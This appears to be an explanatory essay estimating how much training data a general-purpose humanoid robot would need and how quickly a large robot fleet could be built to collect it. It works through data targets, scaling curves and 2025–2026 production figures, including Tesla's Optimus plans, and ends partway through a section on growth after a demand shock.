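# How fast could 100 million humanoid robots be built, and how fast could they gather training data?

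## What is being estimated, and in what units

A humanoid robot has legs, a torso, two arms and a head. Engineers choose this shape because doors, stairs, furniture and tools already suit the human body, so a robot of about the same proportions could do human work without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Companies that make humanoids include Tesla and Figure in the United States and Unitree and AgiBot in China. No one has yet built a general-purpose humanoid, one that could learn an unfamiliar physical job much as a new employee does. Researchers commonly attribute this to a shortage of training data. *GR00T N1* (2025), which describes an open model for controlling humanoids, identifies the scarcity of large and varied datasets as a core challenge.

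One proposed remedy is to build robots in very large numbers and let them record their own experience. Calculating how long that would take is simple arithmetic, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the inputs.

### Why people picture a fleet

Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons. Developers pay heavily to select and clean that text, but *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they do not have to operate a machine to reproduce each sentence. Robot learning needs embodied data, which are recordings that link what a body senses to how it moves and what happens next. Someone has to run a robot or a simulator to create them. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) says that robotics "does not yet have its internet", and *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) reports that web collections of images, text and video exceed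 the available robot data by several orders of magnitude.

The reasons are mostly money and time. Someone has to buy the hardware, and someone has to demonstrate the task in real time. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, adds that examples of rare mishaps are especially hard to collect, though a robot needs them to learn how to recover.

Elon Musk, among others, wants to answer this with a fleet of robots. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in February 2026, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel told him that Tesla's cars supply driving data because people buy and drive them anyway, but nobody can deploy robots that do not work to collect data in the same way. Musk agreed that this was an important difference. He said Tesla would have to "build a lot of robots" and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy" (Optimus is Tesla's humanoid). These robots would supply only part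 of the data. Far more simulated robots would practise alongside them, and the physical ones would help to close the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical machine.

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, proposes a different fleet, made up of robots that already pay for themselves at narrow jobs such as sorting parcels. They would record data as they work and use it to learn neighbouring jobs. This loop is called a data flywheel, because the data improves the robots, which puts more of them to work recording data. Goldberg has a stake in the argument, since he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting machines. The difference between the two plans matters for any estimate because the owner of an academy pays for every hour of data,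 while in a flywheel customers pay for most of it, but only once the robots are good enough to have customers.

### How a humanoid robot learns

Definitions of "humanoid" differ on whether robots with wheels instead of legs count. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) defines a humanoid as having a torso, a head with sensors, two arms, two legs and humanlike hands, but its classification also includes robots with a humanlike upper body on wheels. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025) describes the wheeled base as a common simplification of the ideal design. Some published counts of humanoids therefore include wheeled robots, while others exclude them.

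The control problem is the same whatever is under the torso. A learned program, called a policy, turns readings from cameras and joint sensors into movements. In Figure's *Helix*, for example, the policy takes camera pixels and a text command and outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) defines the mapping exactly for a model that ran on robot arms, some on wheeled bases. At each moment *t*, the observation *o* consists of two or three camera images, a command in words and the robot's joint angles. The policy must model the probability *p*(*A* | *o*), where *A* is the sequence of the next 50 actions, which lasts one second at 50 actions a second. During training, the program mixes random noise into a sequence of actions that a robot carried out, then adjusts the model until it can recover the movement from the noise,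 given the observation. In use, the model starts with pure noise and turns it into a movement in ten steps.

Developers train a model in two stages: pretraining on a large mixed dataset, then post-training to adapt it to particular tasks or robots. Black and colleagues started with a model already trained on images and text from the web. They pretrained it on over 10,000 hours of robot data covering many tasks and several kinds of robot, then post-trained it on five hours of recordings for the simplest tasks and a hundred or more for the hardest. The large, messier dataset includes many mistakes and corrections, so the model can learn to recover from errors, but a model trained only on this data would be clumsy. Post-training therefore uses polished demonstrations, which contain too few mistakes to teach recovery on their own.

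Their tests give some idea of how much pretraining helps. On the task of putting a plastic container into a microwave, the model did significantly better than the other models when each had one hour of recordings for the task. With five hours each, it did about as well as they did. So a large general dataset can replace some of the task-specific data, which is the hope behind collecting it.

Later humanoid models keep the two stages but use different training data. *DeMaVLA* (2026) pretrains on demonstrations from two-armed humanoids, then trains for household folding. *HuGe* (2026) relies mainly on first-person recordings of people, some of which can come from wearable devices, and uses robot data to adapt the model to the robot's body and tasks. *Being-H0.5* (2026) pretrains on human and robot recordings together, then adapts the model to individual robots.

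### One towel, from the headset to the training example

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while its sensor readings and motions are recorded. *TWIST2* (Ze, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for teleoperating a whole humanoid, a Unitree G1, with demonstrations that include folding towels.

The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, holds two controllers and has a motion tracker strapped to each calf. The headset shows the view from a stereo camera on the robot's neck. Software converts the operator's pose into joint positions for the robot, and a second program, trained in simulation to balance and follow motions, keeps the robot upright as it moves. The total delay is under a tenth of a second. The operator uses buttons to open and close the robot's three-fingered hands. With this setup, the robot finds a towel on the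 table, shakes it open, pinches a corner, folds it in half twice, presses along the crease and sets it down on its left.

Meanwhile the computer saves a row of data 30 times a second. Each row holds the camera image and the command for the body at that instant: how fast to move, how high to stand, how to lean and turn, and where every joint should go. A minute of folding gives 1,800 rows. Afterwards someone cuts the recording into complete attempts, trims idle stretches and throws out the failures.

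To make a training example, the program picks one row, such as the moment the fingers close on the corner. The input is the image and the recent commands, and the answer the policy must learn to produce is the next 64 commands, about two seconds of movement. Ze and colleagues used this procedure for picking up a cup and for kicking a box towards a target, but not for folding towels. The robot managed the kicking task on its own in six of seven trials. In *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, Figure claims that a humanoid folded towels fully autonomously after the company changed only the dataset, not the model, but it gives no success rate.

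The saved command is the action label, the record of the movement made at each moment. It may look redundant, since a good video would show the hand moving anyway. But consider the moment when the hand presses on the crease. A simple motor controller of the kind in Ze and colleagues' robot sets the turning force at a joint by this rule:

torque = *K*₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − *K*₂ × joint speed

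*K*₁ and *K*₂ are fixed settings. Once the table stops the hand, the speed is zero and the actual angle stays constant, so the force depends only on how far below the tabletop the target lies. A light touch and a hard push therefore look almost the same on camera, even though they result from different commands.

In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Zhao, Kumar and colleagues have an operator move a pair of small arms by hand while a larger pair copies them. They save the positions of the small arms as the action label, because the difference between the two pairs' positions reflects the force the operator applied.

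Ordinary video has no such column of data. Developers can still mix it into training. In *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026), half of the samples are human videos without labels, but the part of the training that corrects the robot's movements uses only the labelled half. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) surveys another approach, training a model to infer the missing movement from the change between video frames. The inferred labels are guesses, and how accurate they can get greatly affects how many robots anyone needs.

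### The formula

The whole estimate fits on two lines:

useful hours a year = fleet size × recorded hours per robot per year × useful share

years needed = target ÷ useful hours a year

A robot-hour is one robot recording for one hour. A robot-year is 8,766 robot-hours, or one robot recording around the clock for a year. The useful share is the fraction of recorded hours that improves a model about as much as the hours assumed in the target. If the target is based on varied, well-made demonstrations, an hour of a robot standing idle adds nothing to the useful share, and the thousandth hour of an identical task adds very little.

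A fleet of 1,000 robots, each recording for 10 hours a day, collects about 3.65 million hours a year. If half of that is useful, the fleet produces about 1.83 million useful hours a year, or about 208 robot-years of data at 8,766 hours per robot-year. It would take ten years to reach a target of about 2,080 robot-years. Because output is the product of these factors, doubling the useful share adds as much data as doubling the number of robots, and may be much cheaper.

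*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a thought experiment on Substack, uses much the same calculation. It takes the time one robot would need to collect the data if it recorded nonstop, multiplies by ten because no robot does something useful every second, and divides by the number of robots. The factor of ten is equivalent to assuming that a robot running nonstop does something useful 10% of the time.

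Robots can also record far fewer hours than they work. Goldberg notes that thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock but that their owners save little of the data, partly because a welding robot repeats nearly the same motion all day. Ambi's parcel sorters do record data, and he says they gathered 22 years of it in four calendar years. If the 22 years are counted at 24 hours a day, that equals five or six robots recording continuously for those four years.

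Fleet size is the number of robots in existence and working at a given moment, which differs from annual production, the number that factories make in a year. If a factory builds its first 1,000 robots at a steady pace over a year, on average only 500 are at work during that year. With the same hours and useful share as before, they yield about 104 robot-years of data. If the factory continues at that pace and no robot breaks down, the fleet reaches 3,000 by the end of the third year, while annual production is still 1,000. For a growing fleet, the first line of the formula therefore has to be calculated year by year until the running total reaches the target.

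### The binding constraint

When a formula has several inputs, the result speeds up only with more of the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits the pace. People tend to focus on the input they can see most easily, which for a robot fleet is usually the number of robots, whether or not that is the binding constraint.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 robots needs a teleoperator to record data, and that there are only enough operators to run 200 at a time. The yield falls from 208 robot-years a year to about 42. Adding another 1,000 robots would leave it at 42. Hiring more operators would raise it until every robot had one, after which the number of robots would be the limit. In Ze and colleagues' towel demonstration, the limit was the motors, which overheated after the robot had folded three towels in a row.

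Goldberg's argument is about which constraint binds first. General-purpose robots do not exist yet, so they cannot gather general-purpose data. He would therefore start by making robots reliable enough for somebody to employ, using conventional engineering where learning falls short. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also discusses this point. If Goldberg is right, a factory that could build millions of humanoids would not help much at first, because nobody would have enough work for them. Musk's academy is a way around this, with Tesla paying for it.

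The need for robot data could limit progress on physical work without limiting progress towards general AI, but people who discuss robot data often conflate the two. Black and colleagues come close to connecting them. They argue that versatility is where people most outpace machines, that language models know about physical interaction only through abstract descriptions, and that progress towards "physically situated versatility" will require data from robots. Their claim is about systems that act in the physical world. Someone can accept all of it and still expect a system with no physical experience to prove theorems or run an accounts department. In the same interview, Musk describes a separate project for a digital worker that operates a computer screen, and he does not suggest that it depends on Optimus being finished first.

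The consequences of a given number of robot-years depend on which of the two readings is right. If robot data limits only physical work, gathering it slowly delays automated laundry and construction but not software or research. If AI cannot become general without experience in a body, gathering that data slowly delays everything else too.

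## How much data would a general-purpose robot need?

No one has yet trained a general-purpose robot, so every target for the formula is a guess. Some people start from the amount of text used to train language models and convert it into hours of robot time. Others measure how robot models improve with more data and extrapolate. Their targets range from about a million hours to nearly a billion, and a strict enough performance standard would require even more.

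### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

The best-known target comes from Goldberg's August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*. He estimates that one person would need about 100,000 years, or 877 million hours, to read and view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest reported robot dataset, he writes, held about one year of recordings. He calls the difference the "100,000 year data gap".

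The editorial does not show the conversion. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) gives a version that readers can check. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words a minute, an hour of reading covers 23,400 tokens. Sawtell-Rickson puts a language model's training text at 100 million hours, or about 2.3 trillion tokens at that speed. Goldberg's 877 million hours would be about 20 trillion tokens at the same speed.

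These numbers depend heavily on small assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson calls the 100 million hours "20,000 years", but at 8,766 hours a year they come to about 11,400 years. The larger figure would be about right for someone who reads 14 hours a day. Assuming a slower reading speed of 150 words a minute would double the total. Estimates for pictures are even less certain, because they depend on how long a person is assumed to look at each one.

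The larger problem is that the target depends on human reading speed, which has nothing to do with robots. If people read twice as fast, the target would halve, but towels would be just as hard for a robot to fold. Reading time works as a target only if an hour of physical experience teaches a robot about as much as a chatbot learns from the text a person can read in an hour.

Goldberg thinks the comparison, if anything, understates how much data robots need. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says that training robots is much more complex than training language models and so will need much more data. Text is also denser than video. A paragraph can cover a whole life, while a one-minute video of folding contains 1,800 nearly identical frames.

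There are also reasons to expect a lower number. Many robot models, including π0, start from a model that has already learned from the web, so they don't need robot data to learn what a towel is. People also learn physical skills with far less data. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, about 1/7,500 of Goldberg's figure, and can learn most manual jobs. That person had a large head start from evolution, so 117,000 hours is no better as a target for robots, but the comparison makes it hard to believe that physical skill itself requires 877 million hours.

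Goldberg also writes that "at current data-collection rates" a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. This assumes that the world collects about one year of data each year, which was reasonable when the biggest known datasets were about the size of π0's 10,000 hours but is now badly out of date. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the robotics company Generalist AI in November 2025, reports that the company has 270,000 hours of recordings and adds more than 10,000 hours a week, largely from devices that people wear as they work. Ten thousand hours a week is about 59 years of data per calendar year, so at that rate one company would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's target.

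The 1,700-year estimate holds only if the collection rate never rises, and Generalist AI says its rate is accelerating. If the rate doubled every year, the company would collect 100,000 years of data in about 11 years. Goldberg does not expect anyone to wait 100,000 years either. In the interview, he rules out humanoid surgeons and butlers only for the next ten years. Goldberg and Euchner (2026) stress in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* that the data shortage is worst for manipulation and dexterity.

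### Paxton's token count

In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton also starts from language models but reaches a much more optimistic answer. He wants a robot dataset with as many tokens as the one used to train Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. His calculation has five steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens, at 10 tokens a second | 6,338 robot-years |
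| Ten times as long, to allow for idle and useless time, rounded up | 70,000 robot-years |
| 1,000 robots recording at once | 70 years |
| Ten years of simulation for every robot-year | 7 years |
| Ten years of human video for every robot-year | 0.7 years |

The essay gives 6,377 years for the first step, but 200 billion seconds divided by 31,557,600 seconds a year is about 6,338. The error doesn't matter because the next step rounds up by more than the difference.

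The figure of ten tokens a second matters much more. Paxton assumes a camera that takes ten frames a second and counts one valuable token per frame. Robot models turn each image into hundreds of tokens, but he counts only one because consecutive frames are so alike. He says he may be too pessimistic, and nobody has measured the right number. If each frame counted as 100 tokens, the first step would give about 63 robot-years, or 560,000 hours, which is only about twice what Generalist AI had in November 2025.

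The fleet formula already accounts for idle and useless time through the recorded hours and the useful share. Its output should therefore be compared with the 6,338 robot-years from the first step, or about 56 million useful hours. Starting from 70,000 robot-years and then applying a useful share of 10% would count the same waste twice. Paxton may double-count slightly himself, since he already counts each frame as only one token to allow for repetition.

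*A realistic path to robotic foundation models* makes a similar estimate, in which the allowance for waste could account for most of the total. It assumes 1 trillion tokens, 50 samples a second and one token per sample, and arrives at about 40,000 robot-years. Dividing the tokens by that rate gives only about 630 robot-years. The total would reach 40,000 only if more than 98% of the recorded time were worthless.

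The two discounts at the end of Paxton's calculation are the weakest part. He bases the simulation discount on an experiment that paired 10 real demonstrations with 1,000 simulated ones. That suggests dividing by 100, but he doubts that simulation can keep helping so much and divides by ten instead. He bases the human video discount on a model trained on humanoid and human recordings together. Both ratios describe mixtures that researchers tried, and they do not establish that each simulated or filmed hour replaced an hour on a robot.

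The tenfold gains from simulation and human video also don't obviously multiply. If every kind of hour is worth the same, one robot-year, ten simulated years and ten years of video add up to 21 years of data, so the right divisor is 21 and the answer is 3.3 years. Dividing by 100 would make sense only if the simulator multiplied the human video as well as the robot's data.

Paxton acknowledges that the discounts may not "stack". The hard part of robotics might be what happens between the gripper and the object, which video does not record and simulators get wrong. In that case, neither discount applies to the data that matters, and his 1,000 robots would need 70 years. His optimistic conclusion depends almost entirely on those two discounts.

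### What the scaling curves show

Researchers can train robot models on increasing amounts of data and measure how they improve, rather than take a target from language models. Developers of language models did this before they spent heavily on larger models. They fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the results and used them to predict roughly how much a model would improve with more data.

Generalist AI claims such a law for GEN-0, its model for manipulation. The company pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of data, then post-trained them all on the same 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. It measured how far each model's next movement was from the recorded one. The error followed this formula:

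L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error after post-training, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data, and D_c is a constant that sets the scale of the curve. The exponent α determines how fast the error falls as D grows. To halve the error, the developer has to multiply the data by 2^(1/α), so a small α requires a very large increase in data. The text of the post does not include a value for α. The table shows what three possible values would mean for a company that starts with 270,000 hours, if the average sequence length stays the same.

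| α | Data needed to cut the error by 10% | Data needed to halve the error | Hours after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 4 times | 1.1 million |
| 0.2 | 1.7 times | 32 times | 8.6 million |
| 0.1 | 2.9 times | 1,024 times | 276 million |

If the exponent is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the data needed therefore rises from an amount one company could collect to an amount on the scale of Goldberg's gap. A graph of the first few tenfold increases in data could look encouraging with either exponent.

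The model also has to be large enough to use the data. Generalist AI reports that models with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stopped improving early, which it calls "ossification", while models with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, compares models of about 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on 20,000 hours of data and finds that size made less difference than the amount of data. On 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the 5.1-billion-parameter model began to overfit, getting better on its training examples and worse on new ones. Xiaomi has collected over 100,000 hours but used only a fifth of that for these comparisons because of the cost of computation.

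There are several reasons to be careful with GEN-0's law. It comes from a blog post by Generalist AI, which has a commercial interest in the idea that more data will work. The formula implies that enough data would remove all error, but people fold the same shirt in different ways, and no model can predict which way the next person will do it. Extending the curve far beyond the data is also risky. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits curves to results from small models that predict what a robot will see next, then checks the curves against larger models. A power law with a fixed exponent had roughly two to three times the prediction error of one whose exponent could change. That test varied computation rather than hours of data, but Generalist AI takes the same kind of risk when it extends GEN-0's curve to a billion sequences for handling clothes.

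The most serious weakness is that low prediction error does not guarantee success. A robot can match the demonstrator's movements closely for a minute and then drop the cup. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rejected prediction error as its main measure because the error did not reliably follow success. *UniWAM* (2026) reports the opposite for pretraining on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data: as the error fell, real robots succeeded more often. Generalist AI did run some blind trials on real robots, and more pretraining raised the success rate there as well. Its best models reached 99% on some tasks, but they had over 550 hours of practice data for those tasks, so the result does not show that a robot can learn a job as a new employee does.

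### Curves that measure success

A few developers have published plots of success rate against the amount of training data. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks kept rising as pretraining data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar for three kinds of robot. *WLA³* (2026) reports average success of 57.6% with 5,000 hours of mixed data, 65.9% with 10,000 and 81.9% with 20,000. If the next doubling added as much as the last, this model would pass 95% at about 35,000 hours.

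However, the tests came after training on demonstrations of the same tasks. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tested familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately, using models pretrained on 100 to 50,000 hours of egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of people at work. With 500 times as much data, success in familiar scenes stayed between 87% and 89%, but it rose from 49.1% to 73.2% in new scenes and from 21.5% to 42.9% in tests with randomised conditions.

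In the study, success grows with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points. The gain is about 9 points in new scenes and about 8 in randomised conditions. Extending these lines to 90% success gives about 4 million hours for new scenes and more than 40 billion for randomised conditions. The second number is too uncertain to use as a forecast, since the line runs almost six tenfold steps past the last measurement. Still, the two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 for the same model and the same kind of data, depending on how much disorder the robot has to cope with.

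Narrow skills can require far less data. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) note in *Contact-Anchored Policies* that existing multi-task models use at least 1,000 to 10,000 hours of data, and that nobody yet understands well how much is necessary. Their own policies used 23 hours of data to learn to pick up objects and to open and close doors and drawers, and the robot was told exactly where to make contact. In places it had never seen, the robot succeeded on the first try in 83% of attempts at picking up, 81% at opening and 96% at closing. On one type of arm, a generalist model trained on far more data picked up the object 25% of the time, compared with 81% for theirs.

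So the 1,000 to 10,000 hours are what developers have used, which is weak evidence of what a general-purpose robot needs. In Cui and colleagues' system, a person or a separate model chooses the point of contact, and the robot has only three skills. A general-purpose robot would need thousands of skills, including ones that nobody listed in advance. More recordings of a skill it already has would not supply the others, and might not improve that skill either. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), success at folding clothes stopped rising after 120 hours.

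All these curves also describe training that ends before the robot starts work. *Teach and Grow* points out that existing scaling laws do not directly cover a robot that keeps learning on the job and carries each new skill over to the next task. A robot that could do this well might need much less data in advance than any of the curves suggest.

### The cost of precision

Much physical work has to be exact as well as adaptable. Xu and colleagues measured what exactness costs in data. In simulation, a robot arm learned to put a square peg into a square hole from demonstrations by a scripted expert. They varied the clearance between peg and hole from 10 millimetres down to 4, trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations, and estimated how many the robot would need to reach a given success rate. Two other tasks, stacking narrow blocks and rolling a ball to a target, followed the same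 pattern:

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations, P is the clearance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the finest precision the system can approach. As P nears c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows faster than exponentially.

For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres, the clearance at which no amount of data is enough under this formula. If tightening the clearance from 10 millimetres to 5 takes ten times as many demonstrations, the formula implies that going from 5 to 4 multiplies the number by another 8.5, and going from 4 to 3 by another 6,000.

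The data needed to improve reliability rises in the same way. At a clearance of 10 millimetres, the failure rate was proportional to the number of demonstrations to the power −0.72, so halving failures took about 2.6 times the data. At 4 millimetres on the same task, the exponent was −0.19, and halving failures took about 38 times the data. These are measured exponents, which the GEN-0 post lacks, but they describe failure rates rather than prediction error.

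The limit depends on the robot's equipment and the expert's method. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. When the expert went straight for the hole instead of making small corrections at its edge, c fell to 1.27 millimetres, because the demonstrations were easier to interpret. The direct method failed about half the time at 5 millimetres, but Xu and colleagues kept only the successful demonstrations.

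These results come from simulations using one learning method, and the data needed for the tightest clearances is extrapolated, so the exact numbers may not hold on real hardware. But factories have long inserted pegs to much finer tolerances using conventional control, with no training data, so it would be odd to build more robots to record that many attempts.

### Whether data will solve robotics

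This is close to what roboticists argued about at the field's main conference in Atlanta in May 2025. Goldberg moderated a debate on the motion that data will solve robotics and automation, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, published an account of it in *Science Robotics*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the arguments. (CSAIL is the laboratory where three of the speakers work.)

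Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued in favor of data. Rus said that physics gives clean models only in controlled settings, and that no one can write equations for folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes. Engineers previously had to program such recoveries by hand. He compared this to what happened in language and vision when datasets grew.

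Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued that models, meaning explicit mathematical descriptions of how things move and interact, are still important. Kaelbling worried about systems that work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where people can get hurt. Billard thought the comparison with language fails because real-world data is scarce, simulation is limited and physical tasks vary without end. Park said that a learner should not have to rediscover the known principles of motion and force. Animesh Garg wanted to combine models with learning from data. In his examples, robots that had learned only from raw data struggled with unusual cases that a model that included some physics could anticipate.

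The two sides disagree more than it may seem about how much data a robot needs, because a robot does not have to learn from data what engineers can build into it. For example, Cui and colleagues needed only 23 hours of data, but their robot never had to work out from language where to put its gripper. If Kaelbling, Billard and Park are right, a sensible data target could be far below Goldberg's, but reaching it would take engineering that a larger fleet does not provide. If Rus and Tedrake are right, the fleet and the slope of the curve both matter more.

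Neither side has shown that its approach produces a general-purpose robot. Tedrake's apple-slicing example is evidence that recovery can emerge from demonstrations, but slicing apples is only one job. Decades of work with the older methods have not put robots in kitchens. Tedrake concluded that robotics will probably need both approaches and that it may take decades. Paxton used to favour the engineering side, but in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* he sides with data "eventually". He adds that somebody still has to find and select the right data, and that robots will at some point have to learn from their own practice, because people cannot demonstrate everything.

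### A range of targets

The calculations below use three targets, in useful hours, that cover most of the range consistent with the evidence. For comparison, the last column is based on Generalist AI's November 2025 rate and excludes existing data.

| Basis | Useful hours | Robot-years | Years at 10,000 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| About four times GEN-0's data | 1 million | 114 | 2 |
| 2 trillion tokens at 10 a second | 56 million | 6,338 | 107 |
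| Reading and viewing time of a chatbot's data | 877 million | 100,000 | 1,700 |

The low target is a judgement. GEN-0's 270,000 hours did not yield a general-purpose robot, so the target should be higher. Four times as much data would halve the model's error if α were 0.5. That value is generous, because in Xu and colleagues' experiments the exponent for failures rose above 0.5 only for the loosest pegs. It is also unclear whether halving GEN-0's error would make it general-purpose. The high target is based on an analogy rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the curves, since an α of 0.1 also leads to hundreds of millions of hours.

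In the token-based estimate, the number of tokens assigned to each camera frame matters most. Counting 100 tokens per frame instead of one divides the target by 100. What people expect the robot to do matters even more. The extrapolated hours for *Open-HumanWAM* rose by a factor of about 10,000 when the requirement changed from new scenes to randomised conditions. Xu and colleagues' robot would need a better camera or a better teacher before more hours of data could help it insert a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance.

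## How fast could 100 million humanoid robots be built?

How soon a fleet could reach any of these targets depends first on its size. In late 2026 the world has tens of thousands of humanoids. Making 100 million would take far more factories and precision parts than exist today, and nobody will pay for them until buyers want robots in very large numbers. Forecasts of when there will be 100 million therefore depend as much on when that demand arrives as on how many robots factories can make.

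### How many there are now

Even the total for 2025 is uncertain. The London consultancy Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids that year, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Counterpoint Research put installations at 16,000 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Denain and Rivière (2026) also arrive at about 16,000 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. The market research firm IDC counted around 18,000, according to CGTN (2026).

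Analysts often have to guess what companies have sold. Omdia put Unitree at 4,200 robots, but Unitree then announced that it had delivered more than 5,500. Using Unitree's figure raises Omdia's world total to about 14,300. Estimates for Tesla are further apart. Omdia put Tesla at 150 robots, according to the South China Morning Post (2026), while Gizmochina (2026) reports that Counterpoint put Tesla's share at around 5%, which would be about 800 robots.

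Annual totals also depend on whether analysts count robots when they are made or when they are delivered. Unitree made more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025, about 1,000 more than it delivered to customers.

Counts of humanoid robots also depend on whether wheeled models are included. Caixin Global (2026) reports that AgiBot cited Omdia's report in January 2026 to claim first place in the world. Omdia credited AgiBot with more than 5,100 robots, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) notes that the company's range includes wheeled models. About two weeks later Unitree replied that its 5,500 were all "pure humanoid robots", excluding its own two-armed wheeled machines, and suggested that nobody add the different types together. By Unitree's definition, AgiBot's total would fall by the number of wheeled robots in it. The distinction hardly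 matters for recording how hands handle objects, but it matters more for manufacturing, because legs need some of the heaviest-duty gearboxes in the robot.

The counts for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted about 19,100 robots, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. Most of the difference comes from two companies. Smart Analytics Global counted 8,400 robots from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree, while Counterpoint counted 9,700 from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree.

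ChinaTechNews (2026) reports both alongside a claim by a Chinese industry alliance that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that another Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000. The 40,000 figure is hard to reconcile with what the two biggest makers say they have built. Unitree had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). AgiBot had made 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Subtracting their 2025 robots leaves the two companies with at most about 26,000 in 2026, including some made after June. Smaller Chinese companies would have had to ship at least 14,000 in six months, but Counterpoint found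 only about 5,000 from all other makers in the world. A much broader definition of "humanoid" might explain the gap.

Counterpoint's figures are the most useful for tracking growth because they form a series. The firm counted more than 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, 3.4 times the 2025 total. At that pace, production doubles about every seven months.

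Adding 2025's 16,000 robots to the 38,000 gives an installed fleet of 54,000 by the end of September 2026, plus a few thousand older ones. Fewer are working, because some are in storage or broken. A fleet of 100 million would be about 1,850 times as large as the 54,000.

### Tesla's target

On 21 October 2026, Tesla announced that it had begun making Optimus on high-volume lines in Fremont, California. Musk wants those lines to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That would be 1.04 million a year, about 16 times the worldwide rate in the third quarter. Tesla has not said how many it has built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

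The conversion went quickly. The last Model S and Model X cars left Fremont in early May, and Tesla stripped out their production lines in 46 days. It announced its first production-quality robots about five and a half months after the last car. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that most of the equipment to build a million robots a year is already in place. It also reports that Musk's long-term target for a second plant, under construction in Texas, is 10 million a year.

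A factory with the equipment to build humanoids may still lack the parts. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Tesla still has to sort out about 10,000 components and production details, that the hands remain a problem, and that China limits supplies of the rare-earth magnets Tesla needs. In an earlier investor call (AllMind transcript), Musk called Optimus the hardest product Tesla has ever tried to scale up. He said a new electric car can use existing suppliers for its wheels, mirrors and windscreens, but no supply chain exists for humanoids, so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself.

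The schedule also looks tight by Musk's own account. He says production will follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, and he expects work on reliability and service life to last until the end of 2027. Tesla would then be making a million robots a year to a design it had only just finished. The first robots will go to Tesla's own training programme, so early production does not have to wait for customers.

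### Growth after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Almost every employer would want them, and money would no longer limit production. Such a jump in demand is called a demand shock.

Humanoid robot production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025. If that trend continued, about 75 million robots would be built in 2031 alone, and the cumulative total would pass 100 million around the end of that year.

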